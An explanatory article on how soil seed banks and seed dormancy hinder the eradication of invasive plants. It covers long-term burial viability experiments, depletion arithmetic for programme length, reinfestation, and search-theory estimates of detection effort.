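# Soil seed banks and other dormant stages as obstacles to eradicating invasive species

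## What a seed bank is and why killing the plants is not enough

An invasive species is one that people have carried outside its native range and that spreads there, often harming farming or native wildlife. Governments and land managers sometimes try to remove such a species completely. With plants, the work often continues for years after the last visible plant has died, because part of the population is in the ground as seed.

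A site's soil seed bank is the stock of living, ungerminated seeds in and on its soil. Seeds are one kind of propagule, which is any part of an organism that can start a new individual. Other propagules include root fragments and the long-lived eggs and cysts of some animal pests.

Seed banks can be very large. *Weed Seed Biology, Seedbanks and Management* (Fennimore, 2017), a University of California, Davis teaching text, lists counts of 181 to 1,402 weed seeds per square foot at eight places in the Sacramento Valley, or roughly 2,000 to 15,000 per square metre. A single redroot pigweed, a common farm weed, can shed more than 100,000 seeds when it grows without competition.

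Ecologists classify seed banks by how long the seeds last. *Effects of Acmella radicans Invasion on Soil Seed Bank Community Characteristics* (2024) uses the usual three classes: transient banks last less than a year, short-term persistent banks one to five years, and long-term persistent banks more than five. Some researchers count germination seasons instead of years, and call a bank long-term if its seeds can still germinate in their sixth season or later. The class matters when planning a removal. *Effect of Rudbeckia laciniata invasion on soil seed banks* (2022) studied a coneflower that invades meadows and found nearly all of its seeds in the upper layer of soil, which suggests a short-term bank. It concluded that regular mowing should work fairly quickly.

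Persistent seed banks are common among invasive plants. Gioria, Carta and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent soil seed banks promote naturalisation and invasiveness in flowering plants*, compared 2,350 species using seed bank records from their native ranges. Species able to form a persistent bank were more likely to have established wild populations abroad, had done so in more regions, and were more likely to have become invasive. However, the study counted a species as persistent if such a bank had been recorded at even one site. Widespread, much-studied plants are more likely to meet that test, which may explain some of the association.

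### Dormant seeds and seeds that are only waiting

Dormancy is a state in which a living seed does not develop even when conditions would allow it. A bean in a dry packet is not dormant, because it will sprout when it gets water. Botanists call the bean's condition quiescence. *A Perspective on Secondary Seed Dormancy in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2020) also distinguishes the two, because a dormant seed does not sprout even in warm, wet, well-lit soil.

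Whether a seed counts as dormant depends on the test. *Seed dormancy-life form profile for 358 species* (2018) treated seeds as non-dormant if a high percentage germinated within about 30 days across a range of conditions. A different waiting time or range of conditions would change how some species are classified. *The Relevance of a Physiological-Stage Approach Study* (2021) reports the plant physiologist Hilhorst's argument that dormancy is therefore a matter of degree.

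Two mechanisms do most of the work. In physical dormancy the seed coat keeps water out, and the seed cannot begin to germinate until something breaches the coat: abrasion, the heat of a fire, soil microbes, or a trip through an animal's gut. Many legumes have seeds of this kind. Physiological dormancy, the commonest class, has its cause inside the seed. According to Maleki and Soltani (2026), in *Regeneration Strategies in Seed Plants*, the balance between two groups of hormones, abscisic acid and the gibberellins, holds germination back until the seed has been through a particular experience. For many temperate species that experience is a long spell of cold, moist soil, which stops them from coming up in autumn just ahead of the frost. For others it is a period of warm, dry storage known as after-ripening. Such a seed can soak up all the water it can hold and still not germinate. (In some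 other species the embryo is undeveloped when the seed falls and has to grow first, and a few combine a hard coat with a hormonal block.)

Physiological dormancy can also come back. A seed that is ready to germinate but is exposed to flooding or high heat may enter secondary dormancy and not germinate until another season. In California's Salinas Valley, Fennimore's group found that annual bluegrass seed in the soil goes dormant every spring and is ready to germinate again by late summer. The share of common purslane seeds in the bank that were ready to germinate ranged from 0 to 26 per cent over a year. Irrigating or tilling a field therefore brings up only the seeds that are ready at the time.

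Seeds can form a persistent bank without being dormant in the strict sense. Gioria and colleagues' definition includes non-dormant seeds, and in their analysis a persistent bank made a significant difference to a species' chance of establishing abroad, whereas having dormant seeds did not. A small seed that needs light to germinate can lie in the dark a few centimetres down for years until a plough or a burrowing animal turns it up. An eradication crew cannot see either kind of seed, but disturbance will cause the non-dormant seed to germinate and may leave the dormant one ungerminated.

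### Why plants spread germination over years

A seed that stays dormant in the soil produces nothing and may die there. The standard explanation for why plants still hold seeds back comes from *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen 1966). Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, and yield a number of new seeds that depends on the year, or stay in the soil, where some die. He then calculated the fraction that should germinate each year for the population to grow fastest over the long run.

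Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, restate the model in a form simple enough to follow by hand. Years are either good or bad. In a good year each germinated seed leaves Y new seeds; in a bad year it leaves none. A seed that stays in the soil survives to the next year with probability V. If a fraction q germinates, the population multiplies by (1 − q)V + qY in a good year and by (1 − q)V in a bad one. Law and Xue set Y at 4 and V at 0.9. Starting from 100 seeds, one good year followed by one bad year gives these results:

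| Fraction germinating each year | Seeds after the good year | Seeds after the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0 |
| Half | 245 | 110 |
| About 35% | 200 | 116 |
| None | 90 | 81 |

The plant whose seeds all germinate does best in the good year but is extinct a year later. Reversing the order of the two years changes none of the final totals, because total growth is the product of each year's growth, so a single zero makes the total zero. Rees (1994) likewise points out that the line with no dormancy has the highest average yearly growth but dies out the first time reproduction fails. A line whose seeds never germinate also dies out, but more slowly, as the seeds die in the soil.

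If p is the frequency of good years, the best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is q* = (pY − V)/(Y − V) when pY is greater than V, and zero otherwise. If good and bad years are equally common, this is 1.1/3.1, or about 35 per cent. As Y becomes very large, the best fraction approaches p, so a plant with one good year in three should germinate about a third of its seeds each year. Biologists call this strategy, in which the plant gives up some growth in good years for a much smaller chance that its line dies out, bet-hedging.

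Field data fit the idea reasonably well, at least in deserts. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of records on desert annuals at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, where the species whose success varies most with rainfall also have the lowest germination fractions. Maleki and Soltani are more cautious about dormancy in general, noting that researchers have shown a gain in long-term fitness in only a limited number of species, and that delaying germination can be a disadvantage where adults live long and seedlings have frequent chances to establish.

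Spraying affects a plant population much like a bad year does, killing everything that has germinated but leaving the dormant seeds in the soil untouched. Plants with bet-hedging seed banks already survive such years, which makes them hard to eradicate.

### What becomes of one year's seeds

Fennimore, following the ecologist John Harper, compares the seed bank to a bank account. Seeds that fall or blow in are deposits. Seeds that germinate, die in the soil from decay or old age, or get eaten are withdrawals, and the rest carry over to the next year.

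The shares vary considerably with the species and the site. Fennimore cites figures from Forcella and colleagues' work in seven US states, where 31 per cent of the living giant foxtail seed in the soil came up in a year, compared with 28 per cent of the velvetleaf, 15 per cent of the common ragweed, and only 3 per cent of the pigweed and the common lambsquarters. Fennimore counts all the rest as dormant, though some of it probably just lacked light or water. Losses to predators depend heavily on whether the seeds lie exposed. One comparison put them at 69 per cent in unploughed fields and 27 per cent in ploughed ones.

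If a patch of soil holds 1,000 living pigweed seeds, about 30 of them, or 3 per cent, come up as seedlings. Small seedlings are easy to miss, but even a crew that finds and pulls all 30 hasn't dealt with the other 970 seeds. Beetles and rot may have destroyed most of those, or hardly any, and the ground would look the same. Germination is the only one of the four fates that a survey can detect, and only if the shoot reaches the surface.

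A drop in seedlings does not prove that the seed bank has shrunk, because the number that emerge depends on both how many seeds are alive and what share of them are ready to germinate. In the American Midwest, fewer lambsquarters emerged in years with a warm April, presumably because the warmth had pushed seeds back into dormancy. A manager who saw only the seedlings could easily have credited a herbicide for the decline.

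A few plants can leave many seeds in the soil. Fennimore also reports an experiment in which Hartzler let velvetleaf grow in 1990 at one plant per five square metres, allowed those plants to set seed, and then prevented all further seeding. Seedlings came up at 91 per square metre in 1991, 128 in 1992, 34 in 1993 and 23 in 1994. Plots that had held no velvetleaf in 1990 never produced more than 7 per square metre. Subtracting that background leaves more than 1,200 seedlings per parent plant over four years. The most seedlings came up in 1992, two years after the parent plants set seed.

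Ordinary weed control does little to the seed bank. Hoes, flames and most herbicides kill plants after germination. Fennimore notes that a weed that emerges the day after paraquat is sprayed is perfectly healthy, because the herbicide has no activity in soil. Of the tools he reviews, only heat and fumigant gases kill seeds in the bank.

### What eradication requires

Eradication means removing every individual and every living propagule of a species from a defined area, with no near-term prospect of return. In *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, a biosecurity textbook chapter, Hester and Bland (2024) contrast it with two less ambitious aims. Containment keeps the species inside a boundary, or at least slows its spread beyond one. Control, which they call impact reduction, keeps the population low enough that the damage is tolerable. Both can succeed with a full seed bank, but the work must continue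 indefinitely unless a natural enemy of the species can do it instead. Governments find eradication attractive because the spending is supposed to stop.

Eradicating a plant means eliminating every viable seed as well as the growing plants. Hester and Bland contrast this with animal diseases, which culling can eradicate quickly. A weed programme must last at least as long as the seeds remain viable, which can be anything from weeks to decades.

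The New Zealand Department of Conservation calls clearing one known patch of a weed "elimination" and clearing a large area, such as a whole river catchment, "eradication". Citing Panetta and Timmins (2004), it considers eradication feasible only in rare circumstances, because a weed's biology, the difficulty of seeing it or the logistics of treatment can each rule it out.

A programme first has to find every infestation, or separate patch of the weed, which biosecurity staff call delimitation. An overlooked patch keeps producing seed, and searchers cannot find a patch that exists only as buried seed until some of it germinates.

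To eradicate a weed, a crew must remove plants faster than the population can replace them, at every density. Knapp's *Invasive Sleeper Cell Plant Seedbanks* (2018), a short paper from the conservation group The Nature Conservancy, lists this requirement alongside detecting and removing every individual. Killing most of a thick stand is fairly easy, but the last scattered plants take far more searching per plant. If the crew's kill rate falls below the weed's rate of increase once plants are scarce, the population settles at a low level, and the programme is controlling the weed rather than eradicating it.

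New seed also has to stop arriving, or the programme's end date will keep moving back. Knapp warns that the programme's own staff can carry seed into clean areas on their clothes and equipment.

Finally, no plant may set seed until the bank is empty. This turns a few weeks of spraying into a commitment of years, and a lapse can undo most of the progress. Fennimore describes a trial by Burnside and colleagues in which five weed-free years cut the density of weed seed in the soil by 95 per cent. In the sixth year the researchers stopped using herbicide, and the bank rebounded to within 90 per cent of its original density.

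Nobody can count the seeds left across a whole landscape, so programmes track progress by the plants that surveyors find above ground. The later sections use the scheme from *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, 2011). An infestation is in the active phase while crews are still finding plants there. After at least 12 months with none, it moves to the monitoring phase, in which surveys continue. If a plant turns up, the infestation returns to the active phase, which is called reversion. It counts as eradicated only once surveys have found no plants for as long as the programme believes the seeds can live.

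By 2008, the programme against branched broomrape, a parasitic annual that attacks crops in South Australia, had moved 78 per cent of the infested area into the monitoring phase. The programme against chromolaena, a fast-growing tropical shrub in north Queensland, had moved 10 per cent. The broomrape programme required 12 clear years at each infestation, and the chromolaena programme required seven. A single broomrape plant in the eleventh year would return its paddock to the active phase and restart the 12 years.

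## How long buried seeds live and what that does to the length of a programme

The 12 clear years that the broomrape programme required, and the seven for chromolaena, are estimates of how long the last seeds in the soil can stay alive. Biologists make these estimates mainly by burying a known number of seeds, digging some up every few years and counting the survivors. The oldest of these experiments began in 1879, and its current custodians expect it to end in 2100.

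### The oldest burials

William Beal, a botanist at what is now Michigan State University, wanted to know how long weed seeds last in the soil so that he could help farmers rid their land of weeds. *The vitality of seeds buried in the soil* (Beal, 1885) describes how he made 20 identical sets of fresh seeds, each containing 50 seeds from each of 23 kinds of plant. He mixed each set with damp sand and put it in a pint bottle. He buried the bottles about twenty inches deep on a sandy knoll, uncorked and with their mouths slanting downward so that water would not collect inside. The acorns went into the ground beside the bottles, and all of them had rotted within three years.

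He opened the first bottle in July 1884. That year 44 of the 50 curled dock seeds germinated, along with 36 of the chickweed and 19 of the purslane. Thirteen foxtail seeds came up in 1884 and another 21 the following summer, after the sand had dried in a cool room over the winter. Ragweed, black mustard and plantain produced nothing in either year.

In *The Vitality of Seeds*, an earlier note on the same bottle, Beal advised anyone planning a similar experiment to test a sample of the seeds at the start and not to mix small seeds that look alike. He had not tested his own seeds, so his percentages are shares of all the seeds he buried, some of which may already have been dead in 1879.

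Beal opened a bottle every five years. His successors lengthened the interval to ten years in 1920 and to twenty in 1980, according to MSUToday's *MSU plant biologists shed light on 144-year-old seedy mystery* (2023). The seeds of most species were dead within 60 years. *The 120‐yr period for Dr. Beal's seed viability experiment* (Telewski and Zeevaart, 2002) reports that the bottle opened in 2000 produced 23 plants of moth mullein, a tall yellow-flowered weed, two of another mullein, and one mallow, which germinated only after six weeks of cold. In the first bottle, opened 115 years earlier, 50 mallow seeds had produced one doubtful seedling.

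The latest bottle, the sixteenth, was opened in April 2021. Fleming, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *The 141‐year period for Dr. Beal's seed viability experiment*, watched its sand for 244 days. Twenty seeds germinated, eight of them in the first 11 days, and all were mulleins. The team then sequenced the plants' DNA, for the first time in this experiment, and found that nineteen were moth mullein and one was a hybrid of moth mullein and common mullein. Beal had recorded burying only common mullein, so he or a helper must have mixed up some seeds when filling the bottles.

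If all 50 mullein seeds were alive in 1879 and 20 (40 per cent) survived, they have died at an average rate of about two-thirds of one per cent a year. Four bottles are still in the ground, and the next is due to be opened in 2040.

In 1902, J. W. T. Duvel began an experiment in Virginia with many more species than Beal's, burying 107 kinds of crop and weed seed in porous flowerpots filled with sterilised soil. It ended after 39 years, sooner than Beal's. *The natural history of soil seed banks of arable land* (Baskin and Baskin, 2006) combined the two sets of results and listed 27 weeds that still had some living seed after 39 or 40 years. They include velvetleaf, redroot pigweed, lambsquarters and black nightshade, as well as ragweed, black mustard and plantain, the three that had failed in Beal's first bottle. One failed test is therefore weak evidence about how long a species can last.

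Not all of these surviving seeds were dormant. Curly dock (Beal's curled dock) still had living seed after 80 years in his bottles. Baskin and Baskin think those seeds were probably ready to germinate for nearly all of that time and lacked only light.

### Seventeen weeds in Alaska

A more recent experiment in Fairbanks used better methods. Conn, Beattie and Blanchard (2006), in *Seed viability and dormancy of 17 weed species after 19.7 years*, report on seeds buried in October 1984. The researchers put each species in mesh bags of 100 seeds and buried some bags 2 cm deep and others 15 cm deep. They buried enough to dig up four bags per species and depth on each of 15 dates over 50 years.

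They also tested for life more thoroughly than Beal, who counted only seedlings and so could have missed seeds that were alive but dormant. They kept the seeds on moist filter paper for two weeks, then nicked the coats of any that had not sprouted and gave them another week. Finally, they soaked the remaining seeds in tetrazolium, a chemical that turns living embryos pink or red.

After 19.7 years, the seeds of five of the 17 species appeared to be dead: common hempnettle, quackgrass, wild oat, foxtail barley and bluejoint reedgrass. Most of the other twelve species had less than 4 per cent of their seeds still alive. The main exception was American dragonhead, which springs up after forest fires. In that species, 62 per cent of the seeds were alive, and nearly all of those were dormant.

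The subarctic cold did not consistently preserve seeds, although the team had expected it to. In Alaska, 1.9 per cent of shepherd's purse seeds were still alive, whereas 42 per cent had germinated after 20 years in Beal's bottles. For lambsquarters, the figures were 3 per cent in Alaska and 32 per cent after 20 years in a Welsh trial. For rough cinquefoil, they were 1.4 per cent in Alaska and 83 per cent after 21 years in Duvel's pots in warmer Virginia. Differences in burial depth, containers and testing explain some of these gaps. Even so, a manager who relies on a seed lifetime measured in another region could badly overestimate or underestimate how long seeds will survive locally.

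Conn and colleagues summarised each species by its annual survival (s), the share of its seeds that survived from one year to the next. It ranged from 0.12 for hempnettle to 0.98 for dragonhead, with lambsquarters at 0.76. Burial depth made a significant difference for only four species, including wild oat, whose annual survival was 0.20 at 2 cm and 0.50 at 15 cm.

Five years later, Conn and Werdin-Pfisterer (2010), in *Variation in Seed Viability and Dormancy of 17 Weed Species*, dug up the next set of bags. Twelve species still had living seed, the same number as before, but flixweed was no longer among them. Bluejoint reedgrass, apparently dead at 19.7 years, had four living seeds in one of its eight bags. Similarly, early in the study, the researchers found no living hempnettle seed at three openings in a row, then two living seeds in a single bag at the fourth.

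Seeds appeared to come back to life because each opening uses fresh bags, and at the earlier openings the researchers had happened to dig up only bags in which every seed was dead. In most species the surviving seeds had become more clumped over the years, so one bag might hold no live seeds while another of the same species, buried at the same time, was still almost fully viable. Conn and Werdin-Pfisterer suggest that some small pockets of soil are "safe sites" for seeds, but they also allow that some seeds may be hardier from the start.

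### Weeds that programmes want to eradicate

Farm weeds dominate the long experiments. For the species that eradication programmes target, the trials are shorter and usually start after the invasion does.

*Differences in soil seed longevity for two subspecies of the invasive weed* (French, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-year study of bitou bush and boneseed, two forms of a South African shrub that have invaded Australia. The team expected their seeds to differ in longevity because one has a thicker seed coat, and buried both at two depths at two sites in eastern Australia. Many of the fresh seeds were already dead, and many more died within the first couple of years, bitou bush faster than boneseed. A few were still alive at some sites up to eight years after burial. Survival varied a lot between the sites, possibly because one soil stayed moist for longer. French and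 colleagues concluded that new plants become steadily less likely after a site is cleared, but that managers of either weed still need to keep checking for a long time.

*Soil Seed Bank Longevity Information for Weed Eradication Target Species* (Brooks and Setter 2012) gives two independent lines of evidence for chromolaena, which it calls Siam weed. In a burial trial on the wet Queensland coast, with 50 seeds to a packet, 1.5 per cent of the seeds were alive after five years and none after seven. The other evidence comes from a series of soil samples from Bingil Bay, where the Australian invasion was first discovered in 1994. Samples from that time produced seedlings equivalent to 9,050 seeds per square metre. Seven years later the figure was 12.5, and after 12 years nothing germinated.

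Those numbers imply that about 43% of the living seeds survived each year in the packets, assuming nearly all were alive at the start, and about 39% in the open soil, assuming crews let no new seed fall. The two estimates are close for such different methods.

Seeds of Senegal tea, a South American pond plant that has escaped from aquariums and water gardens, survive much longer when buried than on the surface. Panetta (2009), in *Seed persistence of the invasive aquatic plant, Gymnocoronis spilanthoides (Asteraceae)*, put seeds in steel mesh packets in pots of soil, half of them on the surface and half 2 cm down. He kept some pots moist and others waterlogged, and let the rest dry out for three weeks in every four. After three years, only about 3 per cent of the surface seeds were alive. Of the buried seeds, 27 per cent had survived in waterlogged soil, 42 per cent in moist soil and 61 per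 cent in soil that dried out periodically. Buried seeds lasted longer mainly because this species hardly ever germinates in the dark. His fitted curves correspond to an annual survival of about 0.75 for buried seeds and 0.3 for surface seeds.

A hard seed coat can have a similar effect. *Longevity of Weed Seeds After 5.5 Years* reports that six of the 20 weed species buried at Stoneville, Mississippi, still had between 13 and 48 per cent of their seeds alive after five and a half years, while the other 14 had no more than 6 per cent. A high proportion of the longer-lived seeds were hard, or physically dormant.

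### Ageing seeds in the laboratory

A government that has just found a new weed cannot wait eight years to learn whether eradication is affordable. The controlled ageing test, which Long and colleagues set out in *Seed persistence in the field may be predicted by laboratory controlled aging* (2008), gives a rough estimate of how long seeds will last within weeks or months. As Brooks and Setter describe it, a laboratory ages seeds quickly by storing them at 45°C and about 65 per cent humidity, and records how many days half of them take to die. Fewer than 20 days suggests that seeds will last less than a year in the field. Between 20 and 50 days suggests one to three years, and more than 50 suggests over three.

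The test is particularly useful when seed is scarce or burying it would be risky. Queensland's programme against mikania vine, a tropical climber, could not run a burial trial because crews seldom found seed and immediately destroyed any they did find. The programme had assumed that the seeds lasted around seven years. When other researchers ran the test on mikania seed from Fiji, half the seeds had died after 48 days, which puts the species just inside the one-to-three-year class.

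It would be unwise to shorten a programme on that result alone. The test put Senegal tea in the class whose seeds last less than a year, but Panetta's surface seeds lasted longer than that, and his buried seeds longer still. He suggests that seeds in wet soil may be able to repair damage to their cells in a way that seeds in humid air cannot. The test also takes no account of whether seeds will germinate in the dark or how many will be eaten by local beetles. Its top class has no upper limit, so it gives the same result for seeds that last four years and seeds that last a century. The test can help to rank weeds by how long their seeds are likely to persist, but it cannot show when a programme can safely end.

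### How a packet differs from a field

Burial trials have their own biases, some of which lengthen seed survival and some of which shorten it. Seeds in containers last longer than seeds in a field because mesh and glass keep out many seed-eating animals, bottles and pots smooth out swings in temperature and moisture, and no plough turns the seeds up into the light. But seeds in a packet are crowded together, so a fungus can spread easily from one to the next. Brooks and Setter add that water may collect at the bottom of the pipes that hold some buried packets, which would speed up losses.

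It is hard to say which bias is larger. Conn and colleagues compared seed losses in their bags with those in an English study, in which researchers scattered seeds on farmland, let ordinary cultivation work them in and took soil samples each year. Chickweed disappeared about twice as fast in the English fields, at 35 per cent a year against 17 per cent in the Alaskan bags, as one would expect if the bags kept predators out. Lambsquarters declined at much the same rate in both. Hempnettle disappeared faster in the bags, at 88 per cent a year against 61 per cent in the fields.

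Sampling a natural seed bank directly avoids the container, but the counts can be erratic. At one Queensland stream infested with limnocharis, a water weed, researchers sieved 40 soil samples a year and recovered 358 seeds in 2005, 1,252 in 2006, 489 in 2007 and 8 in 2010. No new seed had been confirmed since 2003, so the number in the soil cannot really have tripled in 2006. Silt levels at the site vary and seeds lie in patches, so the count depends partly on where the samples are taken.

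The most serious limitation for eradication is the number of seeds in a trial. If eight bags of 100 seeds are tested and 0.375 per cent of seeds in the bank are still alive, all 800 will be dead about one time in twenty. A result of no living seeds is therefore compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with some 3,700 living seeds in a bank of a million. Clumped survival, as in the Alaskan case, makes a false zero even more likely. *How long can seeds in the ground remain viable*, a gardening article, quotes Beal's 1905 remark that "a living seed now and then left is enough to save the stock".

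For these reasons, Conn and colleagues treat burial trials as a guide to the longest that seeds can survive, which is what an eradication programme most needs to know. Applying the results of a trial of a few hundred seeds to a bank of a million requires some arithmetic.

### The depletion formula

Suppose that a site holds N living seeds and that no new ones arrive. Each year a fraction s of them remain alive and ungerminated. After one year N × s are left, after two years N × s × s, and after t years

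N·s^t.

Seed deaths and germination both count as losses here, which assumes the crew kills every seedling before it sets seed. Conn and colleagues fitted the same curve to their Alaskan data.

A programme wants to know when the expected number of seeds will have fallen to some very small value, e. (The letter stands for a number that the programme chooses, and not for the mathematical constant.) Setting N·s^t equal to e and taking logarithms of both sides gives

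t = ln(N/e) / (−ln s).

The minus sign is there because s is less than one and its logarithm is negative.

If half the seeds in a hypothetical bank of one million survive each year, the expected number left falls to one after about 20 years and to 0.01 after about 27. If 80% survive each year (s = 0.8), reaching those levels takes about 62 and 83 years.

If each seed lives or dies independently of the others, a programme that stops when the expected number of living seeds has fallen to one has a 63 per cent chance of leaving at least one behind. If it continues until the expected number is 0.01, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

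The table applies the formula to a bank of a million seeds, using annual survival rates at or near those of the Alaskan species.

| Annual survival (s) | Alaskan weed with about this rate | Years until half are gone | Years until one seed is expected | Years until 0.01 is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Common hempnettle | 0.3 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.50 | Wild oat at 15 cm | 1 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.76 | Common lambsquarters | 2.5 | 50 | 67 |
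| 0.80 | Shepherd's purse | 3.1 | 62 | 83 |
| 0.98 | American dragonhead | 34 | 684 | 912 |

The dragonhead row extrapolates from 20 years of data to nine centuries, so it is too uncertain to take literally. It does show that preventing new seed and waiting for the buried seed to die is not a practical way to eradicate such a plant.

The size of the bank matters far less than a modest change in s. At s = 0.5, ten times as many seeds add only 3.3 years to the time until only one seed is expected to remain. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 adds seven years, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds almost 70. Unfortunately, s also varies greatly between sites and depths.

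Published seed lifetimes can also mislead when they measure the time to low viability rather than to the death of the last seed. Panetta projected that buried Senegal tea seed would fall to 1 per cent viability in 16.2 years, and surface seed in 3.8. One per cent is a reasonable benchmark for comparing species, but 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 living seeds. If the same rate of loss continued, a million buried seeds would take about 49 years to fall to one. Panetta notes that Senegal tea sets few seeds, so its banks may be fairly small, but even 10,000 buried seeds would take about 32 years.

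### The cost of one missed plant

The formula assumes that no seed arrives after the start. Suppose a programme has reduced the million-seed bank to about 1,000 seeds in ten years, with s = 0.5. The crew then overlooks one plant, which sheds 100,000 seeds, as a large pigweed can. The bank now holds 101,000. Getting back to 1,000 takes ln(101)/ln 2, or about 6.7 years, so one missed plant undoes two-thirds of the decade's progress. At s = 0.8, the same increase would take nearly 21 years to reverse.

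If the crew had missed that plant at the beginning, when the bank held a million seeds, the delay would have been about seven weeks, because its 100,000 seeds would have added a tenth to the bank instead of multiplying it a hundredfold. Mistakes therefore cause longer delays as a programme gets closer to finishing, when plants are also scarcest and hardest to find.

The figure of 6.7 years may be somewhat too high for a species like bitou bush, because many of its seeds are dead when they fall or die soon afterwards. If only a tenth of the new seeds were alive, the delay would be about 3.5 years.

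### A long-lived minority

The formula also assumes that every seed has the same chance of surviving the year, which is doubtful. For Alaskan lambsquarters, the curve that Conn and colleagues fitted predicts about 0.1 living seeds per hundred after 24.7 years, but Conn and Werdin-Pfisterer found 2.8, more than 20 times as many. Ten other species in their study also lost seeds rapidly at first and then very slowly, and most of them declined little between the last two openings.

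There are signs of the same thing outside mesh bags. Miconia is a tree that has overrun forests in French Polynesia. Brooks and Setter recount that on the island of Raiatea, the density of miconia seeds able to germinate fell from 4,500 per square metre in 1993 to under 1,000 in 1995. At that rate, less than one seed would have been left in every ten square metres by 2008, but seeds still germinated from soil samples that year, 16 years after workers had removed the fruiting trees.

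One explanation is that a seed bank contains seeds with different lifespans. Some seeds lie deeper than others, and Panetta's results show how much difference 2 cm of depth can make. Some may sit in Conn and Werdin-Pfisterer's safe sites, and some may have tougher coats. The short-lived seeds disappear first, so long-lived seeds make up a growing share of those left, and the annual survival rate of the whole bank slowly rises.

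A very small minority of longer-lived seeds is enough to change the outcome. Suppose that 99 per cent of the million seeds have an annual survival rate of 0.5 and the remaining 1 per cent (10,000 seeds) have a rate of 0.9.

| Years | Seeds left if all have s = 0.5 | Seeds left in the mixed bank | Long-lived share of the mixed bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 504,000 | 2% |
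| 5 | 31,250 | 36,800 | 16% |
| 10 | 977 | 4,450 | 78% |
| 20 | 1 | 1,200 | over 99% |

For the first few years the two banks are almost impossible to tell apart. A manager who measured the mixed bank perfectly for three years would calculate an annual survival of 0.51 and predict one remaining seed after about 20 years. About 1,200 would actually remain, and the expected number would not fall to one until year 87. A burial trial could also easily miss the long-lived seeds, since a packet of 50 seeds drawn at random from this bank has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them.

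Not all real seed banks are this persistent. At Bingil Bay nothing germinated from the soil after 12 years, and the buried seeds of several of the Alaskan species seem to have all died. But managers cannot tell from a few years of rapid decline whether a seed bank will die out like these or persist.

The average lifetime of a seed does not indicate how long a programme must run. In the uniform bank, if losses are spread through the year, the average seed lasts about 1.4 years, but the expected number of surviving seeds takes nearly 14 times as long to fall to one. Adding the long-lived minority raises the average lifetime by only about a month but lengthens that wait by 67 years.

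## Why infestations come back after they seem clear

A seed bank that has shrunk to a few dozen seeds can easily produce no plants for a year. Suppose 20 living seeds remain in a paddock and each has a 3 per cent chance of coming up in a given year, the share Fennimore cites for pigweed. The chance that none comes up is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54 per cent. If none does, the crew finds nothing, and the paddock enters the monitoring phase with its last seeds still in the ground. When one comes up a year or two later, the paddock reverts to the active phase.

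An infestation can also return for reasons other than leftover seed. Bonneau, Hauser and colleagues list four in *Optimal schedule for monitoring a plant incursion*: the crew may have overlooked a plant, the treatment may have failed, plants at the site may have set seed, or seed may have arrived from another infestation. A crew that finds a plant usually can't tell which of these causes explains it.

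### Finding plants before they set seed

Surveys can find seedlings but not buried seeds. Crews therefore have to keep returning to cleared ground to kill new plants before they flower, as Cacho, Wise and colleagues point out in *Weed Invasions* (2004).

The gap between surveys has to be shorter than the time from emergence to seed set. If a weed takes four months to set seed and the crew comes every three months, any new plant will still be immature at the next visit. If the crew comes every six months, a plant that emerged the day after a visit will have had two months to drop seed.

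*Issues and solutions for researching weed eradication target species*, by Brooks and Setter, reports that Queensland's tropical weed programmes base the interval between visits on how fast each species matures. Limnocharis can seed at any time of year, so crews visit it every four weeks. After adopting that schedule in 2007, they made more than 500 visits to known infestations and found only four possible cases of seed production, two of which were confirmed. Miconia takes at least four years to mature, so a visit every 18 to 24 months is enough. Chromolaena takes about four months to mature and starts to flower in late April or early May. Plants that are too young to flower by then wait until the following year, so crews aiming to prevent seeding concentrate their surveys between February and June.

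Many weeds are hardest to see before they flower, when treatment is most likely to stop them from seeding. Bonneau and colleagues studied orange hawkweed, a small plant with bright orange-red flowers that has invaded the Australian Alps. They estimated that the chance of spotting a plant on one visit is 0.47 before it flowers and 0.99 when it is flowering. A crew that waits for flowers will miss very few plants, but some may already have shed seed, and treatment after flowering prevents seeding only about half the time. Crews were visiting each site up to 12 times a season, but Bonneau and colleagues calculated that eight well-timed visits would be 99 per cent effective. If a programme can make only four visits or fewer, all of them should fall around flowering time, and any extra visits should come earlier.

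### How much searching is enough

Search theory gives a way to calculate how many plants a crew is likely to find. It began as a military method for finding targets such as ships at sea, and Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007), in *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, adapted it to weeds. Its basic quantity is coverage,

c = S × T × R / A,

where S is the searcher's speed, T the time spent, A the area, and R the effective sweep width, which measures how easy the plant is to see. A searcher walking a straight line sees most of the plants close by and a few further off. The effective sweep width is the width of a strip, centred on that line, for which the plants missed inside it equal in number the plants spotted outside it. A sweep width of 4 metres means that the searcher finds as many plants as someone who saw everything within 2 metres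 on either side and nothing beyond.

If the crew wanders at random, the chance of detecting any one plant is

1 − e^(−c),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Random paths cross ground that someone has already searched, so each extra hour finds less than the one before. Evenly spaced parallel tracks do better, and Cacho and colleagues give a second formula for them, which the wartime theorist Koopman derived for aircraft looking for ships.

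A crew searches a hypothetical infestation of 10 hectares, or 100,000 square metres, for 25 hours. They walk at 1,000 metres an hour with a sweep width of 4 metres, so the coverage is 1,000 × 25 × 4 / 100,000 = 1.

| Hours of searching | Coverage | Plants found, random search | Plants found, parallel tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.5 | 39% | 47% |
| 25 | 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 50 | 2 | 86% | 99% |
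| 75 | 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Treatment doesn't always kill the plants that searchers find, so Cacho and colleagues multiply the probability of detection by the probability that the treatment works. If 100 seedlings are growing on the 10 hectares and the herbicide kills nine in ten of those it hits, a random search of 25 hours would find 63 seedlings and the herbicide would kill 57. Two more searches of the same length before the plants flower would reduce the survivors from 43 to about eight. If the seedlings were smaller or better hidden and the sweep width were only 2 metres, coverage would halve and the first search would find only 39.

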